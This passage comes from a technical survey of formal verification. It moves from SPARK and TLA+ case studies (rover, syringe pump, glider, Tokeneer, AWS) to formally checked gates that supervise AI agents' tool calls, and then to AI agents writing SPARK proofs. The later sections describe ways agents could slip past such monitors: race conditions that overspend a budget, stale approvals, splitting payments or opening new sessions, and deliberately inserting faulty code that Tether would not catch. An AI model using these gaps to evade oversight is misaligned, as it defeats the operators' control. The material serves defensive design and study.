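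The procedure for finding a new direction originally looked left and right, turned for a fixed time and ended with the wheels still set to turn. It met its contract automatically because the rover was not going straight. In a small box, the rover would have turned around and driven off without checking the way ahead. Aiello strengthened the contract to require a clear distance of at least 40 units and added a loop that turns the rover and measures until it has that clearance. GNATprove proved the new version without further help.

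That version, which also appears in Electronic Design's *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 4)*, has a flaw that the contract doesn't cover. The program sets a ten-second limit for looking left and right only once, before the first attempt. On later attempts the time has run out, so the rover repeats its first turn without looking again. It still measures the distance ahead before driving, so the flaw wastes time but doesn't affect the proved property.

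### A syringe driver and its screen

The T34 is a portable syringe pump that delivers drugs under the skin over 24 hours, often in palliative care. For a master's dissertation at Swansea University, *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada*, Jean (2025) built a SPARK prototype of the pump's control logic and screens. The manufacturer's requirements are confidential, so Jean reconstructed them from health service training material and from the Generic Infusion Pump project, which publishes models and hazard lists for infusion pumps. The proofs cover only this prototype, not the software in real pumps.

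The modelled pump uses sensors to identify the type of syringe, looks it up in a table and sets the rate. Users don't enter a drug or a dose. Some of the resulting hazards are easy to express as contracts. For example, a 30 ml syringe may hold at most 22 ml of medication, so a precondition can exclude larger volumes. The rate must equal the volume divided by the time, so 0.64 ml per hour for 24 hours should deliver about 15.4 ml. Jean proved contracts for the flow-rate calculation and for the procedure that adds a syringe. A correct calculation can still give the wrong rate if the sensors misidentify the syringe.

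Other hazards depend on how people read the screen. After a nurse inserts a syringe, the T34 displays "Check Syringe" above "Loaded Correctly". An inexperienced nurse may take the first line as an instruction to check a syringe that is already in place. A contract could require the program to show exactly this message in this state, and GNATprove could prove that it does, but the message could still confuse the nurse. Similarly, staff start to ignore alarms that sound too often. Designers have to find such problems by watching people use the device before they can write a better requirement.

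### A glider that its developers could hardly test

*Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty, 2017) describes a larger system. A balloon carries a small glider with weather sensors above 10 kilometres, where the glider detaches and flies back to its starting point. Temperatures down to −50 °C and winds above 100 km/h make realistic tests difficult. The team wrote and verified the software in parallel over three months, mainly aiming to prove the absence of run-time errors. They also proved a few properties of the flight home, such as what happens when the glider loses its GPS signal.

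GNATprove generated 3,981 proof obligations and proved 88.8% of them. The team considered most of the about 450 unproved obligations fixable. Floating-point overflow checks made up 21% of the obligations but took 65% of the analysis time.

| Part of the software | Lines of code | Subprogram bodies in SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Flight application | 6,750 | 82% |
| Device drivers | 32,903 | 16% |
| Run-time system | 15,769 | 9% |

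The drivers and the run-time system, which provides basic services such as task scheduling, were thus checked mostly by testing alone. Nearly half of the driver code consists of generated definitions with nothing to prove, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

The analysis found several race conditions between tasks but missed other faults. In the GPS code, GNATprove warned that an array might be uninitialised. A developer correctly judged this a false alarm and suppressed it. GNATprove then treated the code after that point as unreachable and reported the checks in that code as proved, including one that was certain to fail because an array slice was off by one.

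In another fault, a procedure whose checks had all been proved occasionally stopped with an error when the glider was level and motionless on the ground. The gyroscope values were so close to zero that the processor stored them in a special format. The processor supported this format, as GNATprove had assumed, but a setting in the run-time system wrongly marked it as unsupported.

The team also warns against forcing values into range just to satisfy the prover. Clamping a latitude of 200 degrees from the GPS receiver to 90 removes the overflow but leaves the glider navigating by a faulty receiver. In almost every case where the developers had done this, they found they had overlooked a situation the software needed to handle. They conclude that this kind of analysis can replace unit tests, which exercise one subprogram at a time, but that the assembled system still needs testing.

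### A small monitor over a complex controller

A complex controller doesn't need its own proof if a simpler component can overrule it in time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture. The complex controller normally runs the system, but a simple monitor switches to a simple fallback controller if the system nears an unsafe state. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The complex controller can be a neural network. A payment gate can supervise a language model in the same way.

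AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) adds a program that steers the company's rover along a list of points, though only in a simulator. If the sonar detects an obstacle within the safety distance, the rover's software cuts the power regardless of where that program is steering.

A second monitor checks the program's estimate of the rover's position. The program predicts the position 25 times a second and corrects it whenever a GPS reading arrives, twice a second. Aiello wanted to prove that 13 predictions in a row can't push the estimate out of bounds and that a correction always brings it back far enough. The argument works for exact numbers, but several attempts to prove it for rounded floating-point numbers failed. The program therefore checks the bounds before each step. If a check fails, it abandons the path and returns to the earlier autonomous mode. GNATprove proved that no other run-time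 errors are possible. Aiello concludes that SPARK is a poor fit for such properties of feedback systems and that control theory offers better tools.

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a robot moves at speed v, its brakes slow it at rate a, and a time T passes between an obstacle coming within range and the brakes taking effect. If the sensor's error is at most e, the monitor has to act at a distance of at least

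> v·T + v²/(2a) + e

At 1 metre per second, with T = 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 metres per second squared and an error of 5 centimetres, this comes to 0.4 metres. If the obstacle is a person who may be walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs another 0.9 metres for the 0.6 seconds it takes to stop. GNATprove can show that the monitor compares the reading with 1.3 metres, but finding out whether the brakes still achieve 2 metres per second squared on a wet floor requires measurement.

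The monitor also has to sense the danger. Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) describes a layer that removes illegal actions from a robot's plan before the robot carries them out. A learned model predicts the result of each action, and other components use its predictions to extract the facts that the rules need. The researchers found that problems arise when the robot's perception does not match reality. A proof about the rules would not help, because a correct rule applied to a wrong fact can permit the wrong action. A separate, simple sensor makes the monitor independent of the learned perception but limits it to simple rules. The rover's sonar is good enough to avoid collisions but, according to Aiello, is not good enough for much else.

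*SAFE-SMART* (2025), a paper on evaluating autonomous robots, lists run-time supervision with fallback actions as an approach that lacks formal guarantees. That is fair when the monitor is unverified. A verified monitor does provide a guarantee, but only if the sensors, brakes and timing work as assumed.

Choosing a safe fallback is often the hardest part. The rover can stop and wait for someone to move the obstacle. A glider can't stop in mid-air, so its software lets the computer restart during the flight if the flight-critical task fails. The code that makes this choice is outside SPARK. Stopping the T34 prevents an overdose but may leave a dying patient in pain, and Jean's hazard table includes both overdoses and underdoses. A payment gate can usually refuse safely because an invoice can wait. For a machine, engineers have to work out what "fail closed" should mean before they can verify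 that it happens.

### Tokeneer and NVIDIA's firmware

The US National Security Agency commissioned Tokeneer to find out whether formal development of secure software was affordable. Tokeneer is an access-control station that reads a smart card and a fingerprint and decides whether to unlock the door to a secure area. Its software was written by Praxis, the British company that developed SPARK at the time. In *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (2006), Barnes, Chapman and colleagues report 9,939 lines of SPARK, 3,697 lines of ordinary Ada for supporting functions, and a total effort of 260 person-days. That is about 38 lines of SPARK per person-day, including specification, proof and testing, which is not slow for security software.

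The agency released the Tokeneer code in 2008, and outsiders soon found two problems. In *Tokeneer: Beyond Formal Program Verification*, Moy and Wallenburg (2010) then searched all of the code with several analysis tools and targeted reviews, and found 20 more problems. About half were defects that could make the system fail. Only two of those defects were in the SPARK code, and the rest were in the ordinary Ada, which made up about a quarter of the code.

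Field records seldom include a comparison like this, in which the same team wrote both kinds of code for the same project, but it was not a controlled experiment. The supporting code deals with files and devices, where mistakes are easier to make, and the companies behind SPARK employed both researchers. Tokeneer was also a demonstration, not a product under attack. Even so, a difference this large is good evidence that SPARK reduced the number of defects, though two remained.

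The main public account of NVIDIA's use of SPARK in its products is *NVIDIA: Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, written by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. In 2018 a small NVIDIA team rewrote two security-sensitive C programs in SPARK in about three months. The company then used SPARK for firmware that checks whether a graphics processor's software is authentic before it runs. This firmware is part of the root of trust, the component on which all later security checks depend. By 2022 NVIDIA had more than 50 developers trained in SPARK.

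The account shows that a large company found SPARK practical for small, critical programs and kept using it. It relies on the judgement of NVIDIA's own staff, and a count of vulnerabilities before and after the change would have been more informative. Vendors also have little reason to publish case studies of customers who gave up on their tools, so such accounts cannot show how often adoption succeeds.

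### Amazon's models and an outage

The best-known record of TLA+ in use comes from Amazon Web Services. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, lists six models, some of them written in PlusCal, a notation that resembles a programming language and translates into TLA+.

| Component | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, then more in proposed optimisations |
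| S3 storage: moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB database: replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS disk volumes: volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, but a liveness bug missed |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and confirmation of an optimisation |

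One DynamoDB bug that could have lost data took 35 steps to trigger. The design had already passed reviews and extensive tests, and its author had written detailed informal proofs. In the lock manager, the engineers missed a liveness bug because they had checked the model only for safety properties. They report that colleagues at all levels learned enough TLA+ to get useful results within two to three weeks.

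Reviews and tests had already failed to find these bugs, so Amazon's record is convincing evidence that model checking finds faults that good conventional practice misses. Amazon did not build the same service both with and without TLA+, so the record can't show what the same engineers would have found by spending those weeks on better tests. It also can't show how well model checking would work for teams with less experience of distributed systems.

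Amazon has since adopted P, a language that describes a system as state machines exchanging messages and looks more like ordinary code. According to the 2025 article by Amazon's engineers, cited earlier, it did so because many developers found the mathematical notation of TLA+ difficult. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write. Formal modelling also helped the Aurora database team reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half. Amazon's experience now supports model checking in general more than TLA+ in particular.

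In October 2025 a race condition in the software that manages DynamoDB's network addresses caused a long outage of many internet services. According to Amazon's public summary, one process checked that its plan for the addresses was newer than the current one and was then unusually delayed. By the time it applied the plan, the check was out of date, and the process overwrote a newer plan. A second process then deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed the database's regional address.

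This fault has the same structure as the late freeze. TLC or P's checker can find such a fault in a model that includes both processes and allows the delay. Amazon had modelled DynamoDB's replication years earlier, but a proof or model check of one component does not rule out a fault in another, even within the same service.

### Credit for proofs in certification

Aviation authorities assess most airborne software under DO-178C, a 2011 standard whose supplement on formal methods, DO-333, allows proofs to replace some tests and reviews. Under DO-178C alone, developers run tests based on the requirements and then measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. To use a proof instead, they must choose a sound method, meaning one that never reports a false property as true, and justify every assumption. They must also qualify any proof tool whose results replace other checks, which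 means showing that it is reliable enough for that use.

A proof has no test coverage to measure, so DO-333 requires other evidence. Developers must show that they have verified each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that data does not flow in unintended ways, and that all code has a purpose. For the gate function `Decide`, a proof could replace the 128 tests of the source code. The developers would still have to argue that the contract is complete, a step that should reveal a weak contract. They would also have to show that the compiled program preserves what they proved about the source, and test the software on its actual hardware. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, before DO-333 existed.

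Cars follow a different standard, ISO 26262. It recommends formal verification for software in its two highest risk classes but does not require it.

Neither industry's guidance on machine learning gives this credit to a trained model's judgements. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace code back to requirements, which they cannot do for the individual numbers in a neural network. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks for "learning assurance", which includes evidence about the training data and the model's performance on new data. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with comparable guidance for road vehicles. The existing standards still apply to the ordinary software around the model, and proofs still count there. This favours designs in which a conventional monitor enforces the safety requirement,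 and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for aircraft, F3269, based on such designs.

The rules for other machines are less settled. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving behavior". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that this could include any machine that runs on an AI foundation model, and that the regulation does not explain how to certify one. Its list of high-risk products is narrower, since it refers to machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A manufacturer that assigns those functions to a small conventional monitor may therefore find it easier to show that its machine is safe, provided the monitor can keep the machine safe without relying on the learned part.

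## Gates for AI agents: published models and what products use

A gate between an AI agent and its tools is also a simple monitor over a component that nobody can verify. Developers have only recently begun to publish formal models of such gates. One of these models is for HELM, open-source software that decides whether to allow each tool call an agent proposes.

### The HELM guardian

In April 2026 Mindburn Labs, HELM's developer, published a TLA+ model of the guardian, the part of HELM that combines several checks into a verdict. It resembles the payment gate but has six checks instead of three: freeze, context, identity, egress (outgoing connections), threat and delegation. Each check has the value PASS, DENY, ERROR or PENDING, and the verdict is PENDING, ALLOW or DENY. A separate flag records whether the whole system is frozen, because the freeze check may have passed before the system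 was frozen.

In the model, each check can pass, deny or report an error, and the guardian can allow an action once all six have passed. The freeze can come on, and another step resets the guardian for the next action. A setting called MaxActions limits the model to three actions. TLC checks four invariants, each of which rules out the verdict ALLOW under some condition:

| Invariant | The verdict must not be ALLOW if |
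|---|---|
| FailClosed | any check is in ERROR |
| DefaultDeny | any check is still PENDING |
| AllowRequiresUnanimity | any check is not PASS |
| FreezeOverride | the system is frozen |

A check in ERROR or PENDING is not in PASS, so AllowRequiresUnanimity implies both FailClosed and DefaultDeny. Those two therefore add no requirements beyond the other two invariants. Their names are still useful to anyone reading a failure report, and Mindburn Labs suggests using them in tests and documentation.

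TLC found no violation. It generated 171,825 states, of which 32,775 were distinct. Six checks with four values each, a flag with two values and an action count from 0 to 3 can combine in 4⁶ × 2 × 4 = 32,768 ways. The near match suggests that TLC visited practically every combination and that nearly all of them occurred with only one verdict. Mindburn Labs does not explain the seven extra states. By the formula given earlier, the chance that a fingerprint collision hid a state is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 4 billion.

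### What the four invariants can catch

Ignoring the action count, there are 4⁶ × 2 = 8,192 combinations of check results and freeze, and only one is permitted to lead to ALLOW. If the production code combines the results in a single function, a test could run every combination, as it could for the payment gate's 128. A model check would add to that test only where the order of steps matters.

It would catch, for example, a reset that returns all six checks to PENDING but doesn't clear the verdict. An ALLOW verdict would then remain while the next action is still unchecked, which violates DefaultDeny.

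If the reset cleared the verdict but not the six check results, they would all still show PASS from the previous action, and the guardian could allow the next action without checking it. All four invariants would still hold, because they require only that every check has passed, not that it passed for the current action. The same fault let an old "pass" count for a new recipient in the payment gate. There is no evidence that HELM's reset has this fault, but TLC would not report it unless the model recorded which action each result belongs to.

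The invariants do not cover the late freeze either. FreezeOverride held in every state, so the model must either withdraw an earlier ALLOW when the freeze comes on or prevent the freeze at that point. Withdrawing a verdict in the model only changes a variable, but in a running system the tool call may already have been sent. Mindburn Labs describes no step in which the tool runs, so TLC cannot examine what happens between the verdict and the action.

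A guardian that never allowed anything would also satisfy all four invariants. Using TLC to check that the verdict is never ALLOW, as described earlier, would rule this out if TLC found a counterexample.

According to Mindburn Labs' *HELM AI Kernel* (2026), the software returns ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE. The third verdict, which the model lacks, stops the action and requests more facts, a policy or a person's approval. Khan found harmful orderings around the approval step in all five agent frameworks examined, so a model of event order would probably be most useful for this part of HELM. The developers wrote the program in Go, which GNATprove cannot analyse.

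Mindburn Labs publishes an unusually clear list of what the model does not prove. Besides the correctness of the production code, the list includes the data formats of connected tools, the cryptography behind HELM's signed receipts, the quality of threat detection, mistakes in policies, unbounded liveness, and all possible combinations of customers, identities, policies and delegated agents. The model also leaves out storage failures, distributed caches, timing and concurrency. The company recommends rerunning the check after every change to the guardian and using the invariants as a checklist when designing a new check. It also warns against treating the result as a blanket claim of safety, which is fair for a model this small.

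### A gate inside the language model's output

HELM checks a tool call after the agent has proposed it. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a gate that stops the agent from writing a forbidden call. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it scores every possible next token before choosing one. EHV translates the policy into a grammar of permitted actions and sets the score of any token that would break the grammar to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. This filter runs in a protected area of the processor, which makes it harder for other software on the machine to tamper with it.

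Sharma's example is an agent that recommends doses of cancer drugs for children. A grammar can exclude a dose above the permitted maximum, but it cannot check whether a permitted dose suits the child. Sharma acknowledges that a harmful action that fits the grammar would go ahead and receive a clean entry in the signed audit log. The grammar is also part of the trust base, because EHV does not enforce rules that are missing from it.

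EHV is meant to shorten the time between a change of policy and its enforcement. In Sharma's illustration, 5,000 copies of the agent each make 100 recommendations an hour, which adds up to 168 million over the 14 days that a manual update may take. In the medical example, EHV confirms its policy every 60 seconds and halts if the network is still down when that period ends. At the same rate of recommendations, the agents could make up to about 8,300 under an outdated policy during a network failure. The design's speed is a target and has not yet been measured.

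TLC generated 1,738 states of the EHV model, 324 of them distinct, and found no violation. Sharma concludes that actions that break the policy are unreachable within this bounded model. However, "no non-compliant actions" could mean that every action complies with the grammar in use, or that every action complies with the newest policy. The difference matters when the policy changes while the agent is writing an action. EHV switches to a new grammar only between actions, so the action finishes under the old one, which satisfies the first property but violates the second.

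### What a state count measures

HELM's model has about a hundred times as many distinct states as EHV's. That ratio is no guide to which gate is safer, as a comparison with the two small models of the payment gate shows:

| Model | States generated | Distinct states | Estimated chance that a collision hid a state | TLC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment gate, faulty | 7 | 6 | 3 in 10¹⁹ | Late payment found |
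| Payment gate, repaired | 6 | 6 | 0 | No violation |
| EHV | 1,738 | 324 | 1 in 40 trillion | No violation |
| HELM guardian | 171,825 | 32,775 | 1 in 4 billion | No violation |

The faulty and repaired payment gates have the same six distinct states, although only the faulty one pays during a freeze. The collision estimate does not distinguish them either, since it is negligible in all four cases and concerns only whether TLC completed its search.

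A state count is also easy to inflate. Adding a 1,000-value counter that no rule depends on can multiply the number of states by 1,000. Raising HELM's MaxActions from 3 to 3,000 would give about 25 million states. But every action starts after a reset, so if the reset works, actions after the first few would not put the guardian in any new situation.

The invariant may also nearly repeat a rule in the model, so that it could hardly have failed. In the HELM model, the guardian can allow an action only after all checks have passed, and the invariant AllowRequiresUnanimity requires that all checks have passed whenever the verdict is ALLOW. This invariant can fail only if some other step changes a check result or the verdict. If an engineer instead defined the verdict in the model as "ALLOW if all checks have passed, otherwise DENY", the invariant would be true by definition, regardless of how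 many states the model had.

A better way to judge a model is to introduce mistakes deliberately and see which ones TLC reports. With HELM's invariants, TLC would report a reset that omits the verdict but miss one that omits the checks. These results are more informative than the number 32,775 because they show which faults the check can detect.

### Trying counterexamples on real software

When TLC does find a violation, the counterexample is a sequence of steps that someone can try on the real system. Zheng and Zhang built AgentRFC around this idea. They studied five protocols through which AI agents call tools, edit files and delegate work to one another. They extracted the requirements from the protocols' written specifications, turned them into TLA+ models, and expressed 11 security principles as invariants. One principle, for example, limits delegation:

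> delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

The powers that agent A passes to agent B must be among those that A originally had.

TLC ran once for each of the 11 invariants, because a single run checking all of them would have stopped at the first violation. The researchers' software then turned the counterexamples into tests and ran them on working implementations. This is roughly trace validation in reverse, since the runs come from the model and the tests check whether the code can reproduce them.

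The model checks found 33 violations in the specifications, and 42 tests on reference software confirmed that violations also occur in practice. The recurring weaknesses involve credential expiry, user consent, log completeness, and connections between protocols. In five models that each combined several protocols, TLC found 20 more violations, which arise only when the protocols share a connecting program. Some findings remain confidential while the affected developers address them.

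The number 33 also needs careful interpretation. The protocols require some of the 11 principles, only recommend others, and do not mention the rest. If a protocol has no rule about consent, a model of it will violate a consent principle when checked against it. Zheng and Zhang therefore label each property by how firmly the protocol requires it. They also have a category for violations caused by a wrong assumption in the model. Replaying a counterexample on the real software helps to identify these, because the software may not behave as the counterexample predicts.

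Some of the invariants are weaker than their names suggest. The audit completeness principle requires a log entry for every operation, but its formal version requires only at least as many log entries as messages. A program that logged one message twice and skipped the next would satisfy the formal version.

### Checking the policy instead of the gate

A gate's policy, the set of rules it uses to allow or refuse actions, changes much more often than its code, which may stay the same for months. Google, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have released tools that apply automated reasoning to policies.

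Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. AI agents now draft and rewrite policies, and Google is concerned that an agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs. The verifier translates a policy into formulas for Z3, one of the SMT solvers that GNATprove uses.

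In one of Google's examples, a rule permits network ports 80 and 443, but only in production. An agent shortens the rule to this:

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

In CEL, "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`), so the shorter rule permits port 443 everywhere. The solver searches for an input on which the old and new rules differ, and finds port 443 outside production. Users can also state an invariant as assumptions and assertions. For example, they can assume that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and assert that the policy refuses it.

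The verifier can return "inconclusive" as well as "verified" and "violated", for instance when the result depends on a function it cannot interpret. Google chose this result so that a false alarm would not block an automated release. A team that wants its release process to fail closed therefore has to block the release when the result is "inconclusive". The verifier searches nested data only to a depth that the user can set.

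NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and checks its outgoing requests from outside the sandbox. The software can let an agent read data through an interface while blocking changes through it. An agent's permissions may come from several sources, including the services it connects to, so their combined effect is hard to see from any single rule. NVIDIA's policy prover either shows that all the modelled permissions together stay within a boundary set by the operator or gives a specific action that exceeds it.

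### A budget that a correct rule fails to protect

Suppose the payment agent may spend 400 euros in total and needs approval for any single payment above 100. Somebody writes this rule:

```
approved || (amount <= 100 && total + amount <= 400)
```

A solver can search for a request that the rule allows and that takes the total above 400. It will find, for example, an approved payment of 500 euros. The approval was supposed to lift only the limit on single payments, so the author moves the brackets:

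```
(approved || amount <= 100) && total + amount <= 400
```

Now the solver can prove that no such request exists for any amount and total. TLC is poorly suited to this question because it would have to try the amounts one by one.

For the solver, however, `total` is just a number that arrives with the request. Suppose the agent has spent 270 euros and submits two payments of 90 euros at the same moment. The gate checks the first payment and gets 360. Before recording that payment, it checks the second and also gets 360. It allows both, so the agent has now spent 450 euros. Each result was correct for its inputs, but the second check used an out-of-date input.

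A TLA+ model with separate steps for checking and recording would reveal this fault. Starting from a total of 270, TLC would find a four-step sequence (check, check, record, record) that violates the invariant that the total never exceeds 400. As with the late freeze, the remedy is to check and record in one protected operation.

Neither analysis would reveal that the corrected rule allows a payment of −500 euros unless somebody thought to check for it. Recording such a payment would make room for another 500 euros of spending. Both analyses also assume that the program that evaluates the rule does so correctly. If its code were in SPARK, a tool such as GNATprove could check that.

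### Rules about sequences of actions

Many gates have no access to a running total. AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents, uses policies written in Cedar, a language AWS designed to be analysed by automated reasoning. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that the ordinary checks evaluate each request separately. An agent can therefore place a series of orders that are each below the approval threshold but together exceed the budget. It can also look up one customer's account and then transfer money to a different account number.

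AWS has added temporal policies for such cases. They are written in Dogwood, a new language that extends Cedar, and can depend on what the agent has already done in the same session. A policy can add up the agent's spending, require steps in a set order, or require the account number in a transfer to match the one an earlier call returned.

Temporal policies let a company state rules about the order of events, but the engine that applies them also has to handle events in a safe order. Someone still has to show that the engine cannot approve two simultaneous calls based on the same outdated total. Because the policies apply within a single session, the company also needs to ensure that an agent cannot get a second budget by opening a second session.

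AWS Greenlight, announced as a preview in December 2026, helps customers write the policy. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from material such as a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and any paths by which the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, people can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. The approved policy runs outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot alter it.

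AWS makes strong claims for Greenlight. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in a speech that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*.

The claim about breaking rules is reasonable if "specified rule" means the formal rule and the enforcement software works, but the claim about misinterpretation is not reasonable, because a language model drafts the formal rule from the company's documents. Suppose a manual requires approval for refunds above 100 euros, and the company means the total for each customer. The draft may apply the limit to each refund, so the agent can pay one customer 180 euros in two refunds of 90 without approval. Automated reasoning can show that this rule does not conflict with any other rule, but a person who knows what the company meant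 has to notice that it is wrong.

UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents* reports a more careful claim by Shawn Bice, a vice president of AWS, that the service should make it possible to verify all combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model. Even then, if the gate blocks an agent's error at step 600 of 1,000, the error does no damage, but the agent still has to find the right step to complete the task.

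### Proofs about the policy that runs

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate whose policy and proofs use the same definitions. Tether supervises agents that type commands into a terminal. A command's text may reveal little about its effects, since a single line can start a script that reads files and contacts a server.

Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and intercepts its network traffic. It uses this record to infer a series of simple actions, such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

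In the main example for Tether, a company's inventory file is labeled "sensitive", all other files are labeled "public", and the policy allows uploads of public files only. The agent uploads a report, then copies the inventory over the report and uploads it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label.

A gate that judged each command by itself would have to treat the two uploads alike. The label records the relevant history, as the variable `late` did in the freeze model, and stays with the data through any number of temporary files. Sistla and colleagues point out that without such labels, a policy that refers to past events can trace data through only a fixed number of copies.

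When Tether cannot track where data went, it assumes the data reached every place it could have. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as derived from the first, even if their contents are unrelated. Likewise, once the agent has read the inventory, Tether treats its memory and everything it writes afterward as sensitive. In the example, the agent could not upload even a harmless report written after that.

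The researchers wrote the policy language and the rules for updating labels in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. They proved, among other things, that no combination of rules can bypass a policy marked as required and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. Users can state and prove further invariants of their own policy, for example that an agent cannot use the network after reading a sensitive file. Lean runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so this part of Tether has no separate model that could stop matching the code.

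The proofs do not cover the component that infers actions from system calls. If it misclassified an upload as a local copy, the policy would give the correct verdict for a local copy rather than for the upload. Sistla and colleagues tested this component by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs. The trust base also includes the operating system's kernel, the software that traces and isolates the commands, the network proxy, and Lean's own compiler and proof checker.

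In tests on two collections of coding-agent runs, with 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs between them, Tether blocked every attack within its scope. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The scope excludes runs that act through programs Tether does not trace, such as databases and background services, although Tether can detect these and block them entirely. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges. For example, Tether would not stop an agent that deliberately writes a faulty calculation into a program it is supposed to edit, because this sends no sensitive data anywhere.

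## Experiments in which AI writes the code, models and proofs

Tether limits what a coding agent can do on a computer, but it doesn't show whether the agent's code is correct. GNATprove and TLC can help with that because they apply the same checks no matter who wrote the code or the model. Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing the contracts, invariants and models by hand. Several research groups have now tested how much of this work AI can do.

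In an early SPARK experiment, the AI only had to write missing annotations for existing programs. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) took 16 programs that GNATprove could already verify and removed some of their loop invariants and assertions to create 71 test cases. The paper's tool, Marmaragan, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write replacements, with up to 12 attempts per case. In most settings, it passed GNATprove's error messages from a failed attempt back to the model.

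Marmaragan solved 36 of the 71 cases in at least one of five settings, and the best single run solved 26. It solved all seven cases in which one assertion was missing, but only 4 of the 16 in which a loop had lost all its annotations. The contracts stayed as people had written them, and GNATprove has to prove loop invariants too, so a wrong invariant did no harm beyond making the attempt fail.

### Security software written by agents

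Seventeen months later, AI agents did nearly all the work in an experiment at the German security company secunet, where Cramer also works. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes having them write cryptographic libraries and network software in SPARK, along with the contracts, tests and proofs. Philipp switched the agents from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

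The agent starts from a published standard or a description in ordinary language. It writes tests, then the package specification with its contracts, and then the body with loop invariants and ghost code. It runs the tests and GNATprove, and sorts each unproved check by its likely cause, such as a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant or a limit of the solvers. It tries simple repairs first, such as a narrower type or a more exact precondition, and gives the solvers more time only when those fail. It then repeats the cycle. The agent follows an instruction file with advice on SPARK proofs, and after each project it adds what it has learned to the file.

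The human supervisor chose between the agent's proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for these programs. The SMT solvers could not prove two facts about the arrangement of bits and bytes, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which the user writes out the steps of a proof.

The finished collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, all of them proved. These totals include a hash map that a person wrote. Without it, about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations remain. What the proofs establish varies a great deal:

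| Software | What GNATprove established | Main other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Published test vectors |
| Five families of encryption and signature methods meant to resist quantum computers | Absence of run-time errors | Published test vectors |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness of the parsers, absence of run-time errors elsewhere | Unit tests |
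| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH, which set up secure connections | Absence of run-time errors | Mostly connections to independent software |
| Hash map (written by a person) | Functional correctness | Unit tests |

Test vectors are inputs for which a standards body has published the correct outputs. In AdaCore's terms, most of the collection is at silver level. GNATprove has not shown that any of the network protocols follows its standard, let alone that it is secure. The large number of obligations makes it easy to miss the difference between this code and code with a full functional proof. The SSH code has about 310 obligations per thousand lines, while the hash map, which has a full functional proof, has about 2,800.

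Philipp estimates that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative. Verifying FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant methods, took a junior SPARK developer about six weeks, or 240 working hours, and took the agent's supervisor about six hours. That gives a factor of 40, which falls to about 20 when the time for review and for building the instruction file is included. Both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors, so the estimate does not show how much time full functional proofs would take.

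FrodoKEM, ML-KEM (a second quantum-resistant method) and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees. Even if the true saving were only a factor of five, many more projects could afford this kind of proof.

### Two defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM hides a secret by storing a few of its bits in each of many numbers, and the chosen strength determines how many bits go into each. The agent's encoder always stored two, which is right only for the weakest version. Storing two bits never causes an overflow or a bad index, so GNATprove proved every check. The code also passed the published test vectors for the weakest version, and only the vectors for the stronger versions exposed the mistake.

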